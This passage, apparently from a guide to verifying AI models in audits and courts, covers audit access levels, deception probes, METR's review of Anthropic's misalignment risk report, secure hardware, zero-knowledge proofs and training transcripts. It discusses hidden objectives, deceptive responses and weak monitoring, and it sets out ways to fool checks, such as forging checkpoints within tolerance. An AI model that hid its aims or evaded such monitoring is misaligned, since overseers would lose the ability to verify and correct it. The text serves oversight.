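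An examiner can make cheating harder by testing without warning, through ordinary paid accounts that different people open in different places. She should send the queries gradually and mix them with everyday requests, since *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a platform can cheat more easily if it sees all the questions before answering any. If the provider has to cooperate, she can ask it to answer a much larger set of questions without telling it which ones count. Godinot and colleagues show that a dishonest provider would then have to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch.

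The examiner should also compare the test with the deployment logs. Suppose the official test found no violations in 3,000 queries, but a random sample of 3,000 real conversations contains 12. If the true rate were 0.1%, about the highest rate consistent with the test result, only about one such sample in 14,000 would contain 12 or more violations. Either customers make different requests from those in the test, or they use a different system. To find out which, the examiner can run the 12 logged requests on the test system several times each, with the same settings and earlier messages. If the violations never recur, she has good reason to ask the company what it changed.

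## Inspecting the model and the company from inside

Outside tests can show that customers get a different system from the one the examiner tested, but they seldom show why. The examiner needs access to the company's records and staff, and sometimes to the model itself, to find out.

### What each kind of access adds

Suppose a developer denies that its model holds a songwriter's lyric, and every black-box test has ended in a refusal.

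The developer's documents may settle the matter before anyone inspects the model. If engineers built a filter for song lyrics, somebody probably wrote down why, and an incident report may list the songs whose lyrics the model reproduced before the filter existed. Documents are weaker evidence of what people did, because a written rule that every release must pass a memorisation test doesn't show that anyone ran the test.

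Staff interviews can help with that. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to ask people in several departments how they make decisions in practice, and to compare the answers with the written policy. An engineer may also mention a document that the examiner did not know to ask for.

The developer may already have tested the model for memorisation, with better tools than an outsider has. It could hand over only the favourable results, so the examiner should ask for a list of all such tests and have an expert rerun a few.

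The expert can learn more from a version of the model without filters, and from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the model has a 0.5% chance of reciting a certain verse. From outputs alone, she needs about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the probabilities, she can run the verse through the model once and calculate the 0.5% directly.

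Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. The expert could fine-tune the model to complete song lyrics, leaving the disputed lyric out of the examples. If the model then reproduces a long stretch of that lyric, the words almost certainly came from the original weights. As a control, she should also test the model on a lyric written after the original training.

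Full white-box access also gives the expert the model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing an input). The expert can then look for information that never appears in the output, and alter the activations to see how the answer changes.

None of this helps if the expert has the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer runs many versions at once, including research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for one customer. An audit can be right about the flagship product and still miss a riskier version. In the songwriter's case, the expert could spend months examining the public model when the lyric came from a version built for a karaoke company.

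### Four levels of assurance

In their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level the auditors see more of the company and take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they can find | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its interface, some unpublished documents, a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
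| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the internals of key systems, samples of training logs and data, computing records, staff from several departments | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results, policies that staff ignore | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All weights and training data, internal messages about safety, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, tampered monitoring or hardware |
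| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus short-notice visits to facilities and tests of the chips | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

When the paper came out, only the first level was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected the second by mid-2026 and thought the other two might be ready in 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

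The last column matters most to an examiner. At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them, including written assurances about how it trained the model, so their report may include the company's own claims, presented as the auditors' findings. At the second level, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but they still assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A clean second-level audit therefore can't settle an accusation that a developer hid a training run.

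### Legal powers to look inside

An auditor working under a voluntary contract sees what the company agrees to show. A regulator or a court can insist.

The EU AI Office has had three powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as an escalating sequence. The Office can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can request access to the model through the provider's interface or other technical means, and it can request the source code. Finally, it can order the provider to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it.

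Source code does not show what a model has learned, because that is stored in the model's weights. The Act's article on access does not mention weights. The Office could argue that "other technical means" covers them, and in a dispute about memorisation it should ask for them expressly. The code can show other things, such as a filter, a rule that sends some customers to a cheaper model, or a routine that detects a regulator's account.

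Under Article 101, refusing access carries the same maximum fine as giving a misleading answer.

The Office prefers to begin with informal dialogues. The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", in which the Office asks about the provider's internal testing and safeguards before requesting access. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Dialogue is quick, which a small office needs. But Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office does not want a confrontation. Dialogues also show a provider what interests the Office, so the Office should order the provider to preserve its records before the first meeting.

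On 24 August the Office began sending formal requests for information, which is the first and mildest of its powers. An evaluation would require far more work from its staff. Christoph says the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators is even smaller, and he cites a report recommending at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

Courts have long made software companies let opponents inspect their source code, especially in patent cases. The federal court for Northern California, where many AI developers are based, has a model order for these inspections. The owner puts the code on a secured computer with no internet connection, at its lawyers' office or another agreed place. The other side can read and search the code but can't copy it, though it can ask for printouts of limited portions for court filings. It must also keep a record of everyone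 who inspects the code.

Those terms suit text that an expert can read, but nobody can read a model's weights, so the expert has to run the model, perhaps thousands of times. An order for inspecting a model should therefore also give her suitable chips, let her bring her own test software, and let her take away the results but not the weights. It should also stop the developer from watching the tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for audits because a company that sees the tests can prepare for the next ones.

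### Evidence from a model's activations

Once an expert has the activations, the simplest way to interpret them is with a linear probe, a small detector that researchers fit to activations. To build one for deception, they collect responses they know to be honest or deceptive and record each response's activations as a list of perhaps two thousand numbers. A program then chooses a multiplier for each position in the list, so that the weighted total is high for the deceptive responses and low for the honest ones. The researchers check the probe on examples they didn't use to fit it.

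Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in a thousand is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses at that error rate raises more than ten false alarms for each deception it finds. The researchers also needed the weights, the activations and a separate set of labelled examples, which outside checkers don't normally get. This lack of access is part of the audit gap.

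In one experiment, probing showed that the internal signal for refusing a harmful request fell sharply partway through a model's reasoning, before anything appeared in the output. In a contest to find a model's hidden objective, teams with interpretability tools (methods for studying a model's internal workings) and access to the data did much better than a team with neither, so the contest doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

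A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, cites a medical experiment that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well hazards could be detected in a model's activations and how well the model acted on them in its output. This distinction could decide a copyright case under the Munich court's test, which required people to be able to perceive the lyrics. A trace that only a probe can find might not count as a copy.

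Researchers can try activation patching to find out whether a model uses a piece of information. Suppose a model correctly classifies "the operator must report faults" as a duty, then classifies "the operator may report faults" as a permission. The researchers save the activations from the first run, then repeat the second run, replacing the activations at one point with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards "duty", the model uses what is stored at that point to tell the two apart.

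In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) ran a test of this kind on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and scored how far each patch restored the model's preference for the correct answer. On the question of duty or permission, patching the seventh layer of calculations scored 0.20, above the 0.09 threshold he derived from random patches. The 95% range ran from 0.03 to 0.40, so the true effect could be below the threshold. No layer passed when he reworded the prompt, or when he tested a second question, about which body had authority.

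An expert witness who presented only the first result would have made the court far too confident in it. The court should ask for the same test with reworded prompts and random patches, and let the other side's expert repeat it on weights with the same hash.

### Citing evidence from the wrong case

Even sound internal evidence may mislead if the person writing the report doesn't check that it is relevant to the claim. In his main experiment, presented at a Seoul workshop in July 2026, Yoo measured how often this happens when a language model writes the report.

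Yoo took 60 passages from AI laws and policies and had a model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write audit reports on them. Each report had to identify the issues in the passage and cite evidence. Yoo kept the passages and instructions the same and varied only the evidence, in ten versions, for a total of 600 reports. One version contained quotations and notes from the passage. Another contained internal evidence, meaning the output of four tools that summarise what happened inside Gemma 2 2B as it processed the passage. A third combined the two. In the control version, Yoo swapped in internal evidence from a different passage without telling Qwen.

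Reviewers then scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. The model cited about ten items per report when given its own internal evidence, compared with four when given quotations and notes. It still cited almost ten when given evidence from the wrong case, so the number of citations doesn't show that they are relevant.

In 39 of the 60 control reports, the conclusions were largely correct but the model seriously misused the evidence. The model could read the passage, so it reached sensible conclusions and then supported them with material about something else. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. The model was especially prone to misusing the tool that attaches short, readable labels to patterns in the activations. It cited 93% of the labels when they belonged to the case and 96% when they didn't.

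Correct internal evidence alone also helped little. Reports based on it scored 3.25 for tying their claims to the passage, compared with 4.52 for reports based on quotations and notes. Combining the two kinds of evidence brought that score back to 4.50 and raised usefulness from 4.68 to 4.92, but misuse also rose. The combined package was about seven times as large as the quotations and notes, so the improvement may have come from its size rather than the mixture.

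The report-writer was a small language model, and human auditors might do better. The passage also contained the answer, which would not be true in a dispute about the model itself. Still, an examiner can easily copy the control. After receiving a report full of internal evidence, the examiner can give its author a second package that includes some items from another model, and see whether the author notices.

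### Does approval require an explanation?

*The Open-Box Fallacy* accepts that knowing how a model works is useful evidence, but argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for authorising a use. The paper rejects the view, held by some, that regulators should not allow AI in hospitals, banks or courts until somebody can explain how it reaches its answers.

Understanding how a model works internally is unnecessary where someone can check its outputs independently. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of results, liability, and the power to withdraw a licence. Such understanding is also insufficient, because a perfectly understood system can still be used for the wrong task, with nobody monitoring it and no way to appeal. The paper cites a review which found that only 9% of documents for approved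 AI medical devices in the United States included a plan to study the device's performance after release.

The paper proposes approving each use only if it meets six requirements: a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible person or organisation, a right to contest decisions, and a procedure for withdrawal.

Seth and Sankarapu argue the opposite about claims that a model has no hidden objective, because neither tests nor monitoring of its outputs can confirm them. They want developers to extend voluntary access to probes, patching and comparisons of a model before and after each stage of training. They concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to confirm such claims on their own.

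The surgeon comparison is weaker here because hospitals know a lot about how people behave, and one bad surgeon can harm only so many patients, while a developer can run the same model in a million places at once. But the paper is right about most approvals. A bank regulator checking whether a credit model treats applicants fairly will learn more from its decisions than from its activations. The mechanism matters most when it is the fact in dispute, as when a court has to decide whether a picture is stored in the model's weights.

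### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Outsiders can't check this conclusion from a model's outputs.

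Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks this argument into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. A third is that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent most catastrophic harm. Each claim needs different evidence. Tests can suggest that a model lacks an ability, but confidence in its aims depends on how Anthropic trained and examined it.

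*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had removed from the public version. This was still less access than even the first assurance level provides. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback but kept its conclusions.

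METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It relied less on the safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

These views are compatible, just as an engineer can expect a bridge to carry today's light traffic while finding its safety calculations inadequate. But the reason for METR's agreement will weaken as models become more capable, so a regulator should not apply METR's conclusion to the next model. The legal standard would also matter, because METR's view supports a finding that the risk was probably low but undermines a claim that Anthropic had ruled out misalignment.

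Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An examiner who receives a redacted document should therefore ask someone who has seen the original whether the missing parts strengthen or weaken the claim being checked.

METR had far more access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3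 or 3 times.

METR used this access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers could therefore check less of the work themselves, but METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that evidence had been redacted, and describe in general terms what was missing.

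A British House of Commons committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to supply the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. METR could verify the evidence, but the committee has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

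### What developers object to

Developers worry most that someone will steal the weights. A thief could run the model without any of the company's safeguards, and nobody could recall the copy. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. But an expert can inspect the model without taking the weights away, by working on the company's premises or in a locked-down computing environment. Secure hardware may eventually let her run tests without being able to copy the model.

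The trade secrets objection is stronger against publication than against inspection. Anthropic was willing to show METR the sensitive evidence and objected only to sharing it further. A court can protect trade secrets by sealing documents and limiting access to named experts, as it does with source code. Secrets are harder to protect when the evidence goes to a parliamentary committee or a rival's lawyer, because even one leaked sentence about a training method could be valuable. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and giving the public a summary.

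Cost is a good reason to refuse some inspections. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, $1 million or more for the second level, and several million dollars a year for the third or fourth. But claimants suing over the same version of the same model can share the expense.

### Whether the auditor is independent

A company that chooses its auditor can choose a friendly one. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026), published before these reviews, argued that METR could not be a meaningful check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks such ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for financial auditors. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access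 at will. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside, but those officials have the authority of the state.

METR's record partly addresses doubts about its independence. It took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week project, although it received free use of the company's models. In its October review, METR wrote that the evidence was "far from adequate", which a friendly auditor would be unlikely to do. METR (2026) also published its original and updated reviews of an earlier risk report, with an account of the differences between them.

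Anthropic has also loosened its control. In October it announced that six METR staff were getting company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). But it kept the right to redact, which it used heavily in November, and the arrangement is still voluntary. Gyges is right that an auditor who can lose access has a reason to be careful, even if nobody threatens to remove it.

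Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules, under which auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. From the third level up, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit, and an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. Three of the paper's listed authors work at METR, so they are proposing tighter control of their own profession.

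A court can appoint its own expert and order the developer to admit her, so that the developer can't end the inspection when it dislikes her questions. But few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for an AI company or hope to. The court should ask candidates about past employers, shares, friendships and job applications before appointing one.

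## Proving a claim without handing over the model

When a court-appointed expert inspects a model, everyone who wasn't there has to trust her report. Secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and training transcripts could reduce that reliance, because a developer can use them to prove a narrow claim without handing over the model. All of them begin with a commitment, in which the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights so that it can't later substitute another model.

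### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer. The processor encrypts its memory, so the machine's owner can't normally read or change what runs inside. The processor also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign an attestation, a statement that particular code ran on particular data. Unlike in self-attestation, the developer can't write this statement itself, because it doesn't have the key.

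Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used such an environment to test a model without showing the auditor the weights or the developer the test questions:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the questions and the scoring program.
2. The secure environment starts from a published program, creates an encryption key and signs a statement linking the two.
3. The developer and the auditor check that statement. They then send the model and the test in encrypted form, which only the environment can decrypt.
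4. The environment runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program. The signed result goes into a public log.
5. When customers use the model later, another secure environment checks its hash against the log and signs each reply.

The examiner checks the chip maker's signature and compares the hashes without needing to see the model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use this method in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car was the one that had passed the audit.

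Anyone relying on the audit still has to trust the company that made the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists a series of weaknesses that researchers found in an earlier Intel design. Anyone who extracts a chip's key can sign false results. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which signature to believe. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model.

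Their prototype was slow because it ran without graphics processors (GPUs). Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the 12 cents it costs on an ordinary GPU. They expect secure GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. They also had to compress the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to fit it in memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test and the full version 58.9%, so an examiner should check that the signed score belongs to the version customers use.

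A similar design could help regulators supervise AI agents. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision, and to give participants written proof of what they did there. The Act doesn't specify how to produce the technical evidence. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a prototype that lists the actions an agent needs for its task and the rules that apply, then blocks any action that doesn't fit. The hardware signs a record of every action and decision, which regulators in several countries can check independently. These attestations added less than 1% overhead to running the agent.

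KNOX uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with the rules, so its signature can show that the model approved the action, but not that the action was lawful. It also assumes that the agent's models come from trusted public sources, so it doesn't yet address the case of a developer who supplies an untrustworthy one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Nobody has to trust a chip maker. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main parts, which fit together roughly like this:

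1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and commits to the intermediate numbers too.
3. Its software writes each step of the calculation as an equation. For steps that are hard to write this way, it uses a table of correct inputs and outputs.
4. It combines the equations into a few claims and proves them at randomly chosen points.
5. The examiner's software checks these answers against the commitments.

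Checking a few random points is enough because the software turns long lists of numbers into mathematical curves. If one number is wrong, the whole curve changes, and two different curves of this type can cross in only a limited number of places. Suppose they can cross at most 1,000 times and the examiner picks one point at random from 2 billion. The chance that she picks a crossing and misses the error is at most one in 2 million. To hide the weights, the software mixes in random numbers that cancel out in the check.

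Producing the proof is much harder than checking it, but it has quickly become easier. The table compares an early system for language models with two from November 2026. The figures come from Xia and colleagues, Solberg's *Sable* (2026), and Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| System | Model size | Time to prove on one GPU | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
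|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, in batches | 19 MB | Yes |

Proving a reply with Anthropic's FlashProve still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as a normal run. Few companies would pay for that on every reply, but the cost is trivial for one disputed reply, since a 4,096-token proof with Sable costs about 6 cents. Running 10,000 such proofs, enough for a serious test of whether a model recites lyrics, would cost about $640.

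The examiner should find out what a proof covers. According to Solberg, whose own system is an alternative, FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly, and it can't detect that a provider cut the reply short. Sable checks every token, the random choices and the stopping point, but each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal them. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

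Both systems convert the model to a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic involves rounding that can vary from run to run. Their proofs apply only to the converted version. Sable's version agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's at 91% to 93%. If a developer proves that the whole-number version did not recite a lyric, the version its customers use might still do so. The proof is much stronger if the developer also serves the whole-number version to customers.

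The software can also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers verified the protocol with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match.

A developer can prove a test score in a similar way. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses the inputs, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof for one input of 512 tokens took about 131 seconds, counting only the operations the prototype covers. At that rate, 1,000 such inputs would take about 36 hours on one GPU. The "PoT" in the name stands for "proof of training", but the proof is about the finished model and doesn't show which data the developer trained it on.

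Proving the training itself takes far longer. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning took two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself took. At that ratio, proving a 100-day training run would take about 270 years on the same hardware.

### Training transcripts

An examiner can instead rerun a small part of the training. To make this possible, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. It also records the data, settings and random seeds it used between one checkpoint and the next. Ansari traces this method to a proposal by Jia and colleagues called proof-of-learning. It involves these steps:

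1. During training, the developer hashes each checkpoint and the data for each segment, and lodges the hashes with someone independent.
2. After training, the examiner confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in dispute.
3. She picks segments at random, and the developer supplies the starting checkpoint and data for each.
4. She reruns those segments and compares the results with the checkpoints the developer saved.

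The examiner needs real weights for this, so it matters where she does the work. Ansari describes Shavit's proposal to use a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust. Under the proposal, software built into the training chips would also periodically save and hash the weights, and inspectors would compare the transcript with logs from a sample of the chips.

Honest reruns of training may not match the original exactly because of rounding differences, so the examiner must accept results that are close enough. A forger could exploit this by inventing a series of checkpoints that moves towards the finished model in steps small enough to fall within the tolerance. A more skilled forger could also pick training data that pushes the weights in the required direction.

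The examiner can make forgery harder by measuring how much honest reruns differ on the same hardware and setting the tolerance just above that. If each segment of training normally moves the weights a hundred times further than the tolerance, a forger who relies on tiny steps needs a suspiciously long transcript. Software that fixes the order of every calculation would remove the need for a tolerance, but the developer would have to use it from the start. Ansari concludes that these methods still need research before regulators can rely on them.

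### How many segments to check

Suppose 1% of the segments in a transcript are false and rerunning a false segment always exposes it. The chance that *n* random checks all miss the false segments is 0.99ⁿ, so an examiner who makes 298 checks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance is almost the same whether the transcript has 100,000 segments or a million.

If a training run used 25,000 chips for 111 days and was divided into 100,000 segments, the examiner would repeat about 0.3% of the work, which would take about eight hours on the same cluster. But the developer would have to store 100,000 checkpoints. If the model has 400 billion weights and each takes two bytes, the checkpoints would fill 80 petabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training exactly would add more. With only 1,000 checkpoints, the storage would fall to 0.8 petabytes, but each segment would be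 a hundred times as long, so the examiner would have to repeat about a quarter of the training to be equally confident.

Spot checks are good at catching widespread fraud, such as undisclosed data mixed in throughout the training, but bad at catching a single undisclosed book. If only one segment in 100,000 is false, 298 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. A developer could also cut out a whole stretch of training and join the two ends, leaving only one false segment. To catch this, the examiner should compare every pair of neighbouring checkpoints and rerun the segments where the weights moved unusually far.

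She should choose the sample herself, after the developer has submitted all the hashes. A developer who could secretly redraw the sample 20 times, with a 5% chance of escaping detection each time, would have a 64% chance of finding a sample that hides the fraud.

Sampling can also make individual replies faster to prove. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reveals only a sample of the values inside Llama 2 7B. Committing to the whole calculation took about 6 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove it in full. However, the examiner gets only statistical evidence about the whole calculation and sees some of the weights.

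*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies sampling to the ordinary version of a model, which avoids converting it to whole numbers. With the default 315 samples, a provider has almost no chance of passing if at least half of the calculation is wrong. But the provider could replace just under half of the words in every reply and always pass. That may be enough to catch a reseller who uses a cheaper model, but not enough for a copyright case that depends on thirty words. Song calculates that 2,073 samples would lower the limit from a half to a tenth, with about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof.

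### What is on sale and what is still research

Amazon and Google already rent out secure hardware, and NVIDIA has built it into its H100 chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the tools for checking models in use, covers four large AI services, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, as documented in May 2026. None of them let customers run models inside secure hardware through the service's normal interface, and none signed its evaluation results in a way outsiders could verify.

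Training a large model in secure hardware is harder because the work is spread over thousands of chips. Ansari's April survey, relying on earlier work, reported that secure GPU environments did not yet support jobs that use several GPUs, although NVIDIA had indicated that a later generation would.

Working prototypes of zero-knowledge proofs for model replies already exist, and anyone can download two of them, FlashProve and Sable. In September, Ansari classed such proofs as needing roughly five to ten more years of research because they take too much computation for the largest models. Anthropic released FlashProve less than two months later. Ansari's rating is still reasonable for a service that wants to prove every reply, but it looks too pessimistic for a court that needs to verify only one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered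 you* that Anthropic calls the system "intermediate progress".

Chips that securely count their own operations could help enforce compute thresholds, but they are still a proposal. The H100 has counters, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against a dishonest owner. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

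### Which legal claims the proofs can support

These techniques can show that a particular model produced a particular result, or that a particular dataset was an input. The examiner needs other evidence to connect either fact to the legal question.

| Claim | What a proof can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model recited no lyrics in 10,000 runs." | The committed model gave these outputs to these prompts. | Whether the prompts were a fair test |
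| "We trained on this licensed dataset." | The dataset with this hash was an input to the segments checked. | Whether the licence is genuine, and what went into the other segments |
| "Our training stayed below 10²⁶ operations." | The recorded run used this much computing. | Whether the company trained another model and kept no record |
| "I made this picture with these prompts." | The committed model made this picture from this prompt and seed. | Who typed the prompt, and whether it gave them creative control |

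A proof could also help distinguish memorisation from retrieval. If it covers the model's entire input, including hidden instructions and any documents the system fetched, and the lyric isn't there, the lyric must have come from the model itself. A developer accused of copying would probably not volunteer such a proof, but a court could ask for one.

No proof about one model can show that a company has no others. To support such a claim, inspectors would also have to account for the company's chips and electricity. Lui (2026) similarly argues in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that, under an agreement to pause training, proofs that declared computers are running only approved models would need to be paired with measures to account for undeclared computing.

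Creative control is harder to prove this way. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle have confirmed that Jason Allen used 624 prompts without disclosing them, but the Copyright Office accepted that number without one. The Office lacked the wording of the prompts, which such a proof would have kept hidden.

### Why regulators do not ask for them yet

Sceptics point out that no regulator requires such proofs, and this still appears to be true. Ansari found in April that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures for training compute. In October, Duddu and colleagues wrote that the rules on sandboxes do not specify the technical mechanism. *AViD Workshop 2026* says demand could arise if governments and developers agreed to slow AI development and needed credible evidence that the others were complying. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large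 language models* (2026) also mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of development as a possible use.

In a single lawsuit, an inspection is usually better, because an expert who can look around may find things that nobody thought to put in the claim. Proofs are more useful when many people need to check a result and none of them is allowed to see the model. The House of Commons committee that asked Anthropic for METR's redacted evidence was in that position. A signed test score could have let its members check the figure without learning any trade secrets. But METR also relied on interviews and staffing data, which no proof about a computation can verify.

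## Ruling when the fact stays uncertain

A court cannot refuse to decide a case because the logs are gone or no expert can interpret the weights, and an agency must eventually grant or refuse an application. When the evidence doesn't settle the fact, the result depends on who had to prove what, and sometimes on whether the examiner can postpone the question or ask a different one.

### Putting the burden on whoever holds the records

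Normally the party who makes a claim has to prove it. This works badly when the other side holds the evidence, so some courts and laws require that side to explain itself.

A Chinese user named Tang posted about 200 words of advice on part-time work and learning to drive. The platform's software classified the post as unlabelled AI content, and the platform hid it and banned him for a day. Tang said he had written it himself and sued. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing* (2025) translates the Beijing Internet Court's summary of the case. The court said that a user should normally offer some initial evidence, such as a draft or a source file, but that Tang could not have any because he had written the post live. The platform controlled the detector and judged its results, so the court expected it to justify the finding.

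The platform supplied the algorithm's official filing details, but the court could not see how they related to the dispute. The platform's human reviewers had looked for strong signs of human emotion, a standard the court found unscientific. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation. The platform appealed but later withdrew the appeal.

The court only had to find that the platform had no factual basis for punishing Tang, not that he wrote the post. People who make pictures with AI, such as the designer who lost her case over the butterfly-shaped chairs, can usually save their prompts and settings, so the court's reasoning also explains why courts can be stricter with them.

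US credit law puts a similar duty on lenders before any lawsuit begins. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender who refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the minimum score. The rule has no exception for complex models, so a lender can't use the excuse that nobody understands how its model works.

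With a simple scorecard, the reasons are easy to find. If an applicant scores 12 points below average for her debts, 9 below for her short credit history and 1 below for her time at her address, the first two are the principal reasons. A neural network doesn't add up points this way, so the lender has to estimate how much each factor mattered, and two reasonable methods can give different answers. An examiner can test a stated reason by changing only that item, rerunning the model and checking whether the score moves.

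Shifting the burden lets a claimant force a company into an expensive search with an unsupported accusation. The examiner should therefore ask for some initial evidence from anyone who could reasonably have it.

### What each kind of mistake costs

The burden of proof should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, and uses a check that flags 60% of false claims and 5% of true ones. The check flags 120 false claims and 40 true ones, so 75% of the 160 flagged claims are false. Of the 840 claims it passes, 80 (9.5%) are false.

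Suppose also that the agency does €1,000 of harm each time it rejects a true claim. The table shows the total cost of the agency's mistakes under three policies.

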